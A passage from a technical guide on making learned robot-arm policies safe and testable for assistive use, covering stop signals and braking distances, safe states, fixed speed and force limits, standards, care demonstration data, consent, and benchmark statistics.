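Twenty successes also give little information about rare failures. If the stop failed 14% of the time, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, so the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 14%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of stops fail, a team would need about 300 trials without a failure. These trials take little time if the robot can be told to stop every ten seconds, and they should include commands in the user's own voice when the user is tired.

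Xiao and Cossovich do not report a rate of false stops, which matters because a detector that halts the arm whenever someone on television says "stop" will tempt people to switch it off. The detector also stops working if the laptop crashes, so this path needs the regular confirmation messages too.

### How far the arm travels before it stops

Whatever the signal, the arm keeps moving while the user reacts, while the signal is given and while the system responds. It then needs some distance to brake:

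d = v(t_react + t_signal + t_system) + v²/2a

Here v is the arm's speed and a its deceleration. With 0.5 s to react, 0.4 s to say the word, 0.21 s for the system and braking at 1 m/s², an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 31 cm before stopping. At 0.05 m/s it travels about 6 cm. The table repeats the calculation for other signals. The times for the head switch and gaze are assumptions, as is using the same 0.21 s system time for every signal.

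| Signal | Time to give it | Travel at 0.25 m/s | Travel at 0.05 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head switch within reach | 0.2 s | 26 cm | 5 cm |
| Muscle gesture | 0.24 to 0.44 s | 27 to 32 cm | 5 to 6 cm |
| Spoken "stop" | 0.4 s | 31 cm | 6 cm |
| Gaze held on a button | 1 s | 46 cm | 9 cm |

Speed affects the stopping distance far more than the choice of signal does. The distances for speech are slightly overestimated because VoiceGuard's 210 ms already includes the braking of a small, light arm. Leaving out the braking term would shorten the faster case by 3 cm. An arm holding a full cup can't brake much harder than 1 m/s² without spilling. At that rate the surface of the drink tilts by about 6 degrees and rises 4 mm at the edge of a cup 8 cm wide. At 5 m/s² it would rise 2 cm, even without sloshing.

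The half-second reaction time is optimistic, because it applies to someone who has already decided that the movement is wrong. *Somatic Safety* (2025) includes a timed transcript of a workshop with dancers and robot arms, in which an able-bodied operator had no other task than to watch with her hand over the emergency button. When the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards a dancer's legs, she took about two seconds to press the button, and by then the arm was close to the dancer's thigh. At 0.25 m/s, an arm would travel 58 cm during those two seconds and the time the system takes to respond and brake.

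It is therefore more useful to start from the distance and work out the speed. If T is the total delay before braking and D the distance the arm may still travel, the highest safe speed is

v = a(√(T² + 2D/a) − T)

With the spoken-stop delay of 1.11 s, the arm can move at up to 24 cm/s when it is 30 cm from the face, 9 cm/s at 10 cm and 4 cm/s at 5 cm. For a user whose total delay is 2.5 s, the limit at 10 cm drops to 4 cm/s. The delay T should be based on the slow responses in the timed rehearsals described earlier.

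### Where the arm should wait after a stop

*Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014), the international standard for personal care robots, defines a safe state as a condition in which the robot presents no impending hazard. Whether a stopped assistive arm is in a safe state depends on where it is and what it is holding at that moment. An arm that freezes with a hot drink over someone's lap is still dangerous, and so is one that has stopped against a breathing tube. An arm that stops in front of the wheelchair's joystick traps its user. The safe states below, for giving the user a drink, are a starting point for a team to adapt with the user and an occupational therapist.

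| Phase | Problem if the arm simply freezes | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the cup | Usually none, unless the arm blocks the joystick or a tube | Hold still, then fold away when the user asks |
| Gripping and lifting | The cup hangs just above the shelf | Keep the grip and lower the cup to the shelf |
| Carrying over the table | The grip may slip during a long wait | Keep the cup level and lower it to the table |
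| Passing over the lap or chest | A hot drink stays above the body, where a leg spasm can knock it | Keep the cup level and go back along the same path to the table |
| Cup tilted at the lips | The drink keeps running, and the cup may press on the face or a tube | Turn the cup upright, then draw back about 10 cm |
| Setting down and letting go | A half-open gripper may drop the cup | Keep hold until the cup stands on the table |

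The same requirement follows from the general standard on emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015). It requires that the stop create no additional hazards and need no further intervention, and that a person can decide to press the button without considering what will happen next. A stop does not meet this last condition if the user has to work out whether "stop" will make the arm pour tea over their chin. The standard allows an emergency stop to trigger other functions, including reversing a motion, so a short retreat is compatible with it.

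However, retreating may frighten a user who has just said "stop", and an arm that has caught a ventilator tube will pull on it as it withdraws. The retreat should therefore be slow and should halt at slight resistance or a second "stop". It should also be scripted, since the learned policy may be what failed. For a user with a tube near the mouth, a team may prefer to have the arm turn the cup upright and wait for the word "back" before retreating.

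Cutting the power also stops an arm, but the effect depends on the arm. The Jaco falls when the power goes off, and Kinova's user guide tells people to support its wrist first, which a user who can't lift a hand cannot do. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes Franka arms with brakes that lock each joint when the power is cut. The team also added a software stop that holds the arms in position and lets a helper move them by hand. If someone is caught between the arm and a headrest, the software stop is better, provided a helper is there. Anyone choosing an arm for use near the face should ask what it does when the battery dies.

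### Limits that hold whatever the policy outputs

Any stop signal can fail, so the last protection has to work without one. A team can put a small program with no learned parts between the policy and the motors to check every command against fixed limits. VoiceGuard checks a request for speed and reach, among other things, before the arm moves, but a VLA keeps producing new movements after that, so the limits have to apply to each one.

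The speed limit should fall as the arm gets closer to the body, following the formula above. Zhang and colleagues' system makes 12.5 movements per second, so a limit of 5 cm/s allows 4 mm per movement. If the policy outputs a 2 cm step, the program can spread it over five periods to keep the intended path. But the ten movements that normally take 0.8 seconds then take four, and the arm relies on old pictures throughout. Near the body, it should instead take new pictures after every two movements. The Jaco's hardware limits it to 20 cm/s, and at that speed it travels about 24 cm before a spoken command stops it. The Stretch 4's arm, lift and base move twice as fast as its predecessor's, according to *Hello Robot's latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger* (Wessling, 2026). The company's chief executive, Aaron Edsinger, called the basic design much safer than its competitors' but said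 that the safety layer was unfinished and the robot was not safety-certified.

**Reach and keep-out zones.** The Jaco can reach 90 cm, which takes in most of a seated person. An arm that serves drinks has to come close to the user, so keep-out zones cannot cover the whole person, but they can cover the eyes, the throat, any tubes and the wheelchair's joystick. The program opens a narrow corridor to the mouth only during a drink that the user has confirmed. It has to check the robot's elbow and forearm against the zones, as well as its hand. It also has to move the zones when the seat reclines, because the user's head goes back while the arm's mount may stay where it is.

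An arm that measures the torque in its joints, or estimates it from motor current, can stop when it meets more resistance than expected. The force limit should depend on what touches the person, because 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, is mild through a padded surface and painful through the edge of a spoon. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that the 2025 standard for industrial robot applications sets separate limits for pressure and force, and distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that pushes it but lets it move away. The standard doesn't cover care at home, but the distinction is useful. A head against a headrest is clamped, and a team should treat most contact with a person who cannot pull away as clamping too.

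The arm can stay within all these limits and still slowly pour hot tea onto someone's chest. Automatic alarms are meant to detect when the task itself is going wrong, but removing the hazard is simpler. For example, a lukewarm drink in a lidded cup with a long straw needs no tilting, and the gripper can stay well away from the face. ISO 13482 ranks this kind of inherently safe design above added safeguards, which can fail, and above instructions, which people may not follow.

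### What the standards assume about the person at the button

In mid-2026, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was still current, and its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was a final draft awaiting approval. ISO 13850 dates from 2015, and ISO has had it under periodic review since October 2025. Both editions of ISO 13482 exclude robots that are medical devices, which may rule out many assistive arms, although ISO notes in the 2014 edition that its principles can be useful for the excluded robots.

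ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts, and an emergency stop device as one that is "manually actuated". On a literal reading, a spoken word or a held gaze does not qualify. The stop must also stay in force until someone resets it by hand. If a visitor presses the button and leaves, a user who can't reach it can't release it, and the arm stays where it is until somebody else comes. The user's own stop should therefore be a separate function that they can also cancel, with the latching button kept for other people. Under the standard, an emergency stop must never replace other safeguards, which is another reason to build the limits on what the arm can do first.

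ISO 13482 makes the operator responsible for starting, monitoring and stopping the robot. A user may be the operator, the person who benefits, or both. Someone who is alone in the house and asks for tea by voice is both, but may be able to do only part of the operator's job. The standard requires the maker to consider users' differing physical conditions when identifying hazards, so the maker cannot assume that the user has a working hand. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the earlier public draft of the standard's replacement, also lists the possibility of avoiding harm as a factor in how reliable a safety function must be. A user who cannot lean away has almost no chance of avoiding harm, so the safety functions should be more reliable.

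The new edition will not provide these numbers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises the update for setting no limits and proposing no test methods suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does include an example test for braking distance in an annex, so the criticism doesn't apply to every kind of test. But braking is the smallest part of the distance in the calculations above. Most of it depends on how long a particular person takes to notice, decide and signal, which a team has to measure with the user.

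## Getting demonstration data for care tasks

A learned policy learns from demonstrations how to wash a shoulder or hold a cup at a comfortable angle. Limits on speed, reach and force can keep the arm from hurting its user, but they don't provide these skills. Very few demonstrations exist for tasks that involve a person's body, so developers start from recordings that other people made for other purposes, often without a robot, and then decide what to record themselves.

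### Why there are so few recordings

For *MolmoAct2* (2026), a general robot model, a team recorded 34,500 demonstrations in two months, of tasks including folding clothes and packing medication. Demonstrations with a person receiving care can't be collected that quickly. Someone who used the arm to drink ten times a day would produce 3,650 recordings in a year, and each one would require their effort and bring a gripper close to their face.

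Many users also can't demonstrate by hand, and steering by joystick produces poor training data. Even the able-bodied people in Wang and colleagues' study paused often while steering, and imitation learning would copy the pauses. The *MolmoAct2* team limited how long the robot could stand still in a recording and how often the operator could retry. Most joystick recordings by people with impairments would probably exceed both limits.

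Assistive arms also come in many kinds and small numbers. Joint angles recorded on a six-joint arm don't match those of a seven-joint arm, and moving the camera mount changes the picture. Pooling data across robots can still work, as Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-H-Embodiment* by combining data from 20 medical robot platforms and more than 50 institutions. They attribute the scarcity of clinical data to safety protocols, ethics boards, privacy rules and the difficulty of recording from proprietary robots. Home care faces similar obstacles and has no pool of that size.

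### Hours for care and hours for everything else

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes ABC-130K, the largest open collection of teleoperated robot demonstrations. Companies have gathered far more data by recording people working without a robot. Xiaomi trained a 2026 model on recordings of people using hand-held grippers, and Generalist's *GEN-1* (2026) used recordings from cheap devices that people wore while they worked. The care recordings come mainly from *OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), *HHI-Assist* (Saadatnejad, Hosseininejad and colleagues, 2025) and *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026).

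| Source | Amount | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Over 500,000 hours | People at work, no robot |
| Xiaomi | Over 100,000 hours | People using hand-held grippers |
| Allshire and colleagues | 3,553 hours | A two-armed robot doing 195 tasks |
| Nelson and colleagues | 780 hours | Medical robots, mostly surgical |
| *MolmoAct2* | 720 hours | A two-armed robot in household, factory and café tasks |
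| Liang and colleagues | 19.8 hours | Therapists caring for manikins |
| Saadatnejad and colleagues | About 3.3 hours | Volunteers helping each other sit up or stand |
| Lakshmipathy and colleagues | About 36 minutes | Clinicians washing volunteers |

ABC-130K is about 180 times as long as *OpenRoboCare*, and the last three rows contain no robot demonstrations. Liang and colleagues list one longer care collection, SONAR, which has 37.3 hours of motion-sensor readings from 14 professional caregivers but no video.

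The big collections should help with fetching. *GEN-1* averaged 99% success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones after about an hour of robot data for each. Results from surgery give some reason to doubt that this success carries over to work on the body. Nelson and colleagues cite a suturing benchmark on which three general VLAs did worse than a small policy trained from scratch on around six hours of suturing. Their own VLA, which was trained further on the 780 hours of medical data, completed a full suturing test in 25% of trials, while every other model completed none. The gap may be smaller for washing an arm, which is closer to housework than suturing through an endoscope is, but a developer should still expect to need recordings of care on top of general data.

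### Therapists and manikins

Liang and colleagues recorded 21 occupational therapists, 19 of them final-year students, doing 15 tasks once each. Ten of the tasks were dressing or undressing, and the others were a bed bath, a bedpan, hair brushing and two transfers with a hoist. Three depth cameras, motion capture and gaze-tracking glasses recorded the therapist, and each of the two manikins was covered with 44 pressure sensors. The dataset contains 315 recordings. The advertised 31,185 samples come from multiplying five kinds of data, 15 tasks, 21 people and 19.8 hours.

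These recordings are most useful for measuring forces, learning the order of steps and training perception. Washing took about 0.1 to 2 newtons, and turning the body could take more than 20 to 30. Over 90% of the therapists put on the sleeves of a T-shirt or vest before the neck. A standard body-pose detector scored 0.02 out of 1 on the bathing images, 0.57 after training on one therapist's recordings and 0.78 after training on five, so a few hours of care data can evidently make software much better at locating joints covered by a towel.

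A manikin, however, can't stiffen or report that a grip hurts. The female one weighs 17 kg, less than a third of what a woman of that height usually weighs. Weight affected how therapists worked, as they rolled the heavier manikin onto the bedpan instead of lifting its hips. Liang and colleagues chose manikins to represent people who need full assistance, but many users of assistive arms have partial strength, spasms or tremor. Volunteers who move on purpose can fill part of this gap. Those in *HHI-Assist* were healthy laboratory staff who needed no care experience, and Saadatnejad and colleagues don't guarantee that the volunteers' lifts are safe in a clinic.

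### From a clinician's hand to a gripper

Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied people aged 22 to 31 with a wet wipe. The clinicians wore gloves with 65 pressure pads per hand. The 128 captures last about 17 seconds each and cover the arms, legs and back, with one capture of a face. None show the hands, which were hard to track, or the chest and pelvis, which the ethics board restricted.

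When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressure came from the hand that steadied the body. A single arm with a two-finger gripper has no second hand to do this, so someone or something else must support the limb. Copying the clinicians' wrist positions also failed, partly because the robot arm had a smaller workspace. The team instead transferred the locations where the clinician had touched the skin and computed the arm's movements from those.

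They then replayed a back wash on a mannequin at a twentieth of human speed. At that speed, an average capture would take more than five minutes. Without feedback, the robot's soft hand pressed too hard and shook the mannequin. Pressure feedback largely fixed this but created a new fault. When friction curled the fingers, they could no longer produce the expected pressure reading, so the controller could push the arm further into the body. A time limit now interrupts that push. Lakshmipathy and colleagues don't consider the system ready for people, chiefly because no existing method tracks a moving person's shape quickly enough.

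### A hidden operator on a real wheelchair

In *A Multimodal Data Collection Framework for Dialogue-Driven Assistive Robotics to Clarify Ambiguities* (2026), Liu, Hawkins and colleagues recorded a Kinova arm on a power wheelchair, the kind of robot this work is meant for. Participants talked to the robot, which they believed was autonomous. An operator in another room answered through a voice changer and steered the wheelchair and arm with virtual-reality controllers, seeing only the robot's two camera views. The method yields matched speech, images and robot movements, which the therapist recordings can't provide.

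The operator needed over 30 hours of training for this. The five participants were about 23 on average and had never used assistive technology, so their speech and posture may differ a lot from those of intended users. Liu and colleagues kept 53 of 66 trials, discarding any with a drop, a collision or too much force. They discarded 2 of 33 trials with doors and drawers, 4 of 13 feeding trials, and 5 of 9 trials of throwing away rubbish.

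### Simulated skin and cloth

In simulation, a policy can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. *RCareWorld*, by Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022), simulates six people with disabilities, using published clinical measurements of their joint range and muscle strength. Policies trained in it by trial and error succeeded in 92% of simulated feeding trials, 99% of bathing trials and 93% of dressing trials. For bathing, success meant only that the sponge reached the elbow without too much force.

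The simulated policy also received the robot's exact pose. In the real test, the team put printed markers on one volunteer's shoulder and elbow to locate the start and end of the wipe. Four of five trials succeeded, not counting those in which the camera misjudged the markers. With only five trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Adding soft tissue to a simulated body also slowed the simulation from 507 to 87 frames per second. But *GenPHRI* (2026) cites dressing controllers that were trained in simulation and still worked with real garments and moving arms, so simulation remains an option for tasks involving cloth.

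*WheelArm-Sim*, by Liu, Sultan and colleagues (2026), provides 232 simulated recordings of 13 tasks for a wheelchair with a robot arm. Operators steered by keyboard, moving 2.5 cm per keypress, so the motion is far from natural. The simulator has no human model, so the tasks don't include feeding. As a trial, the team trained a small network on picking up mustard and compared its predicted movements with the recordings. This comparison doesn't show whether the arm would have picked the mustard up.

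### One user's habits

A therapist's routine is a sensible default, but the user may want something else. Liang and colleagues note that therapists in the clinic follow the person's preference about which side to lift from, and a manikin has no preference. General robot projects deliberately reduce the influence of any one operator's habits, which is why *RoboDojo* (2026) used four operators to record each task. A policy trained on such data can learn several ways to bring a cup, and the random noise it starts from determines which one it uses, so the same user may get the cup from the left one day and from the right the next.

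Caregivers who know the user could demonstrate that person's way of doing things. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of how well care providers can teach a robot. Nurses, therapists, relatives and friends of older adults will make three visits to a test home at Georgia Tech and teach a pair of Jaco arms by moving them by hand. On the first visit, they will practise dividing tasks into skills and watch videos of an expert. On the second, they will get feedback on their plans from a language model and can watch the robot replay a skill or preview it in augmented reality. On the third, they will choose their own tasks. A comparison group will skip the first visit.

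The paper describes the design but reports no results. Its learning method needs few demonstrations because it tracks object positions instead of learning from raw images. However, it requires a stored shape for each object, which brings back some of the preparation that tags required.

### Consent and privacy

A camera on an arm that feeds someone films their face, their medicines and whoever else is in the room. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for certifying care robots task by task, classifies all video of patients as specially protected data under EU privacy law. It would require a legal basis, as little footage as possible and a limit on how long it is kept. For wheelchair transfers, it would allow filming only during the transfer, typically under 90 seconds, and require renewed consent before any footage is stored.

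Every way of reducing the exposure has a drawback for the developer. Manikins keep patients out of the pictures, but the therapists remain identifiable, and Eide and Holt point out that replacing their names with codes doesn't change this in law. They also note that *OpenRoboCare*'s terms allow only non-commercial research and teaching, so a company can't simply build a product on it. Saadatnejad and colleagues published motion-capture data and withheld the video, which protects the volunteers but leaves no images for training a camera-driven policy.

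The hidden-operator study required deceiving its participants, so Liu and colleagues told them the truth afterwards, asked for consent again and let them withdraw their data. Withdrawal becomes harder once a policy has been trained on the recordings, because deleting a file doesn't remove what the network has learned from it. The consent form should therefore state whether the team will retrain the policy after a withdrawal. A user who depends on the arm may also find it hard to refuse, so the arm should work equally well for someone who declines to be filmed. The same issues arise if the arm keeps recording after installation.

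### What to record

Teams should use general data and scripts as far as possible before recording new demonstrations. They can start by trying an existing model on the user's cups and drawers, but it may fail. Partway through development, Allshire and colleagues trained six models on 7,000 hours of robot data, and none turned mugs upright in more than 2% of trials. New recordings are most useful for the approach to the mouth and for other daily tasks that users dislike asking others to do. Bathing can wait because Madan and colleagues' scripted robot already does part of it well. Lifting a person isn't feasible with these arms, which are built for objects as light as a cup.

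The choice of demonstrator involves a trade between skill with the robot and knowledge of the user.

| Demonstrator | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operator | Smooth robot movements | Dozens of hours of training, and no knowledge of the user |
| Therapist | Safe handling and suitable force | Scarce time, and often no experience with robots |
| Family member or paid caregiver | Knows the user's habits | Time taken from care, and little evidence so far on how well they teach |
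| User with a joystick | Own preferences and own view | Slow, tiring and full of pauses |

A good compromise is for an operator or caregiver to steer the arm while the user directs, for example by asking for the cup to come lower or more slowly. If the caregiver guides the arm by hand, the camera images may show their hands, which won't be there when the policy runs alone. Steering the arm remotely avoids this.

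The amount of demonstration data used per task varies widely. Zhang and colleagues used about ten minutes per task to adapt a VLA, and the 100 demonstrations per task in *RoboDojo* take about an hour. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes 532 hours, much of it laundry, for just over a dozen household tasks, or roughly 40 hours each. Dressing is likely to need an amount closer to that used for laundry.

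For drinking, 100 demonstrations at two minutes each, including resetting the scene, would take the user more than three hours. A reasonable first plan is to record those 100 with a stand-in sitting in the user's wheelchair, then about 20 with the user over several short visits, with the seat both upright and reclined. To see whether more recordings would help, a team can set some aside and measure how far the policy's predicted movements differ from the recorded ones. Allshire and colleagues found that this error tracked real success, whereas the usual validation loss did not. However, a team can't use the error to predict a success rate or how the arm will fail.

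Teams usually discard failed demonstrations because imitation learning copies mistakes. Failures should stay out of the policy's training set, but they are worth keeping because teams can later use labelled failures to train the software that raises an alarm. Allshire and colleagues released more than 100 hours of policy runs with scores, and *RFM-HRI* (2026) describes a hospital-supply robot that fails on purpose so that researchers can record people's reactions. Keeping failures requires storage, time to mark where each one went wrong, and a further request for consent, because the user may not want anyone to keep a video of soup running down their chin. Staged spills should use lukewarm water and a stand-in for the user.

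## Testing a policy against the clutter and change of real homes

The demonstrations for a drinking task might all be recorded in one kitchen in one week. Later, there might be low winter sun on the table, a new tablecloth, or a wheelchair parked ten centimetres further to the left. The team has to find out which of these changes make the policy fail before the arm brings anyone a drink. Published success rates are a weak guide, since the same model can succeed in 97% of runs in one test and 7% in another.

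### What changes in a home, and what the arm then does

In simulation, researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best of the ten VLAs tested succeeded in 97.6% of runs. The table shows how seven kinds of change affected two of them, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 94.2% and 97.1% of runs without any change. The last column gives the results of a newer method from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

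| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 79.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Noisy or blurred images | 79.4% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Extra or moved objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 82.1% |
| Reworded instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Moved camera | 15.8% | 59.7% | 69.7% |
| Different starting pose of the arm | 6.6% | 37.2% | 66.0% |

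Changes in lighting and background lower these models' success rates fairly little. Fei and colleagues attribute the tolerance to lighting mostly to the wrist camera. When they blacked out the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. But low sun can dazzle a wrist camera too, and the arm may then hover or close its gripper before it reaches the cup.

Extra objects on the table barely affected five of the models, but success dropped sharply when the target was in a new position. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. In a kitchen, an arm controlled by such a model would reach for the place where the cup stood during the demonstrations and miss it if the cup had been moved.

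Neither LIBERO-Plus nor the later benchmark LIBERO-MOR includes transparent objects. A camera pointed at a drinking glass mostly records the table behind it, and a depth camera may measure the distance to the table instead of the glass. The gripper may then close in the wrong place or knock the glass over. The simplest remedy is to use the same opaque cup every day.

If a caregiver bumps the camera bracket, every image the policy receives shifts. The arm will probably miss by a similar distance each time, which helps whoever has to find the fault. A change in where the wheelchair is parked is harder to recognise. It moves the table relative to the arm, so the arm may begin a familiar movement from the wrong place and run into the table's edge. The closest condition in the results table above is a different starting pose, where π0 almost always failed.

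The user is also part of the scene. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that most robot training data comes from places with nobody in them, so it is unclear how VLAs behave around people. A person can also block the camera's view. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 changes at three strengths, pairing each changed run with an unchanged one from the same start. Blocking part of the view lowered success the most, to an average of 32.7% of the models' normal rate. Wrong readings of the robot hand's position lowered it to 39.1% of normal, and delayed commands, which can occur in a home if the policy runs on a distant server, lowered it to 47.7%.

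A policy can score well on reworded instructions while largely ignoring them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models tended to carry on with the original task, and success fell almost to zero. If a user asks for water, the arm might therefore bring tea without hesitating. Other models are too sensitive to the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that adding competing content to it stopped two of the seven VLAs they tested almost completely, even at the mildest setting, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73% of their normal success.

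Newer methods have clearly improved on the 2025 results, but unevenly. The method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) is much less affected by visual changes but is still weak when the wording of a command or the arm's starting pose changes.

### One model, success rates from 7% to 97%

The gap between benchmarks and real rooms is easiest to see with a single model, and π0.5 has been through most of the current tests, including two large ones on real arms. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions choose their own tasks and scenes and run two policies back to back on a Franka research arm without knowing which is which. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies at 124 sites, including homes, between 17 September and 28 October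 2026. The simulated RoboDojo result comes from *XPolicyLab* (2026).

| Test of π0.5 | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Simulation, no changes | 97.00% |
| LIBERO-MOR | The same tasks with one change at a time | 62.68% |
| RoboArena | Real Franka arms, evaluators' own tasks, 667 runs | 46.95% |
| RoboDojo | 42 simulated tasks, some needing precision or memory | 6.91% |
| RoboColosseum, after fine-tuning | Real Franka arm, 100 demonstrations per task from the same site, 125 runs | 84% |

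The RoboArena figure comes from Song and colleagues' count in May 2026, when the older π0 stood at 35.25% over 1,125 runs. In their own table-tidying test, π0.5 alone did far worse. By June, according to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, newer policies such as DreamZero and Spirit were near the top of RoboArena, though Spirit's ranking was based on few runs. Such rankings are a poor basis for choosing a model, because *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 5,106 RoboArena runs of seven policies and could not separate the best five with 90% confidence.

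RoboColosseum tests π0.5 alongside four newer VLAs (GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2) and three newer general AI models that control the arms directly (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7). Without task-specific fine-tuning, none of them exceeded 13% success in any task category. Even on tasks that the evaluators rated easy (1 to 4 out of 10), the systems together succeeded in 30.7% of runs. The tasks and robots differ from RoboArena's, so the lower success rates don't mean that the models got worse.

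Simulated scores also go out of date within months. The best policy on the RoboDojo simulation leaderboard had a success rate of 14.88% on 4 August 2026. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) lists its own system at 84.42% on a leaderboard dated 24 October that covers the same five groups of skills.

For an assistive arm, the most relevant result is the 84% after fine-tuning, because a team installing one can record demonstrations in the user's home. This is the average of five tasks, which ranged from 68% for closing a laptop to 100% for putting a mug on a coaster. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the demonstrations with the same robot and in the same place as the tests, so the figure applies to a home that has hardly changed since the recording. Results also depend on the arm. GR00T N1.7 led on the low-cost SO-101 arm with 82.4% but scored 42.4% on the Franka, so a team has to test the policy on the arm it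 will install.

### Moving a VLA to a UR5 arm

A small team's experience may be closer to what an installer would face. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) moved OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT to a UR5e, a common industrial arm, with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. They built six datasets of 30 to 120 recordings, mostly of picking up and placing an object, and varied the objects, camera position and wording between datasets.

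Without fine-tuning, the robot moved in one direction for a while and stalled. Moving the objects did not change its path. During fine-tuning, OpenVLA's accuracy on the training data quickly reached 100%, but much the same happened when the team replaced the images with black ones, so the model had evidently learned to predict the movements without using the images. OpenVLA-OFT trained more normally and produced plausible short movements, but it drifted from the intended path when it had to continue from the results of its own movements. A much simpler imitation network trained on the same recordings drifted less.

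Hochedel and Lalonde report no success rate and tested older models than Nguyen and colleagues did, so their results don't show that the transfer is impossible. They attribute the trouble to the whole chain of data, coordinate frames, image processing and control. Their black-image test is worth copying because it takes minutes and doesn't require moving the arm.

### How much a number of trials can show

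The range of about 56% to 94% for Xiao and Cossovich's 16 deliveries out of 20 is a 95% interval. Its lower end is the rate p at which 16 or more successes would occur in only 2.5% of such tests:

Σ C(20, i) pⁱ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summing from i = 16 to 20, so p ≈ 0.563

The upper end of the interval, about 94.3%, is the success rate at which a 20-trial test would produce 16 or fewer successes 2.5% of the time. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%, and with 160 in 200, to about 74% to 85%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many trials.

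The reasoning behind VoiceGuard's 20 successful stops also gives the number of runs needed to support a claim of at least 95%. A policy that only just reaches 95% would complete n runs in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 successes without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. Each permitted failure adds about 30 runs, but also makes it less likely that bad luck will sink a good policy:

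| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 97% | Chance of passing if it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 28% | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 32% | 93% |

The team has to choose a row before the first run. A policy with a true success rate of 80% will score 19 or 20 out of 20 in about 7% of tests. If the team makes a trivial adjustment after each disappointing result and starts again, it has about a 30% chance of getting such a score within five attempts. Badithela and colleagues warn of the same problem when testers decide when to stop as results come in. Their method allows testers to look at interim results because it holds those results to a stricter threshold.

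These calculations account only for chance variation between runs. If all 59 runs take place on one sunny afternoon with the cup in the same spot, they are evidence only about those conditions. Even with a true success rate of 95%, someone who drinks ten times a day will see a failure every other day on average.

### Failures that waste time and failures that can hurt

Two policies that each deliver the cup in 95 of 100 runs have the same success rate, even if one misses the cup in its five failures and the other tips it over the user's lap. After a miss, the user only has to ask again.

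Nguyen and colleagues let evaluators end a run that might damage the robot or the objects, and score it as an ordinary failure. In their published results, LingBot-VLA v2 scored 0% both for putting a marker in a holder and for a drawer task on a two-armed robot. It failed the marker task in all 25 runs, but the evaluators stopped the drawer test for safety after one run.

A successful run can also be dangerous, for example if the cup arrives but the robot's forearm has slid across a breathing tube. Testers should therefore make two entries for every run, one for whether the arm completed the task and one for the worst hazard along the way:

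| Hazard | Examples |
|---|---|
| None | The arm misses the cup over the table, stalls, or brings the cup late |
| Near miss | The speed or force limit cuts in, the drink comes within a centimetre of the rim, or the tester reaches for the stop |
| Could hurt | The drink spills on the body, the gripper presses on the face, the arm pulls a tube, or it brings the wrong medicine |

The right category depends on the person and on what the arm is holding. If the arm drops a phone, most people can pick it up, but a user who can't and is alone may have lost the only way to call for help. Wu and colleagues similarly note that a knife is dangerous when it points at someone and may be safe when it points away. The log should therefore include what was in the gripper and which way the object faced.

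Serious failures are too rare for a home test to measure their rate. After 59 runs without one, the true rate could still be 5%. To show a rate below one in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 runs without a serious failure, or 100 hours at two minutes each. Even at one in 1,000, a user who has ten drinks a day with the arm would have three or four serious failures a year. Protection has to come from the limits on speed, reach and force, which the team can test directly. With a dummy in the wheelchair, it can command the arm to move too fast, push too hard or reach for the eyes, and check that the limits stop it every time. Each test takes seconds. Near misses are also useful because they are more common than injuries and show which part of the task comes closest to causing one.

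### A test plan for one home

The plan below is for one task, with the limits already working and a tester at the stop button.

1. **Let the user choose the task and define success.** For a drink, this might be "the straw reaches my lips within three minutes, and I don't have to lean".
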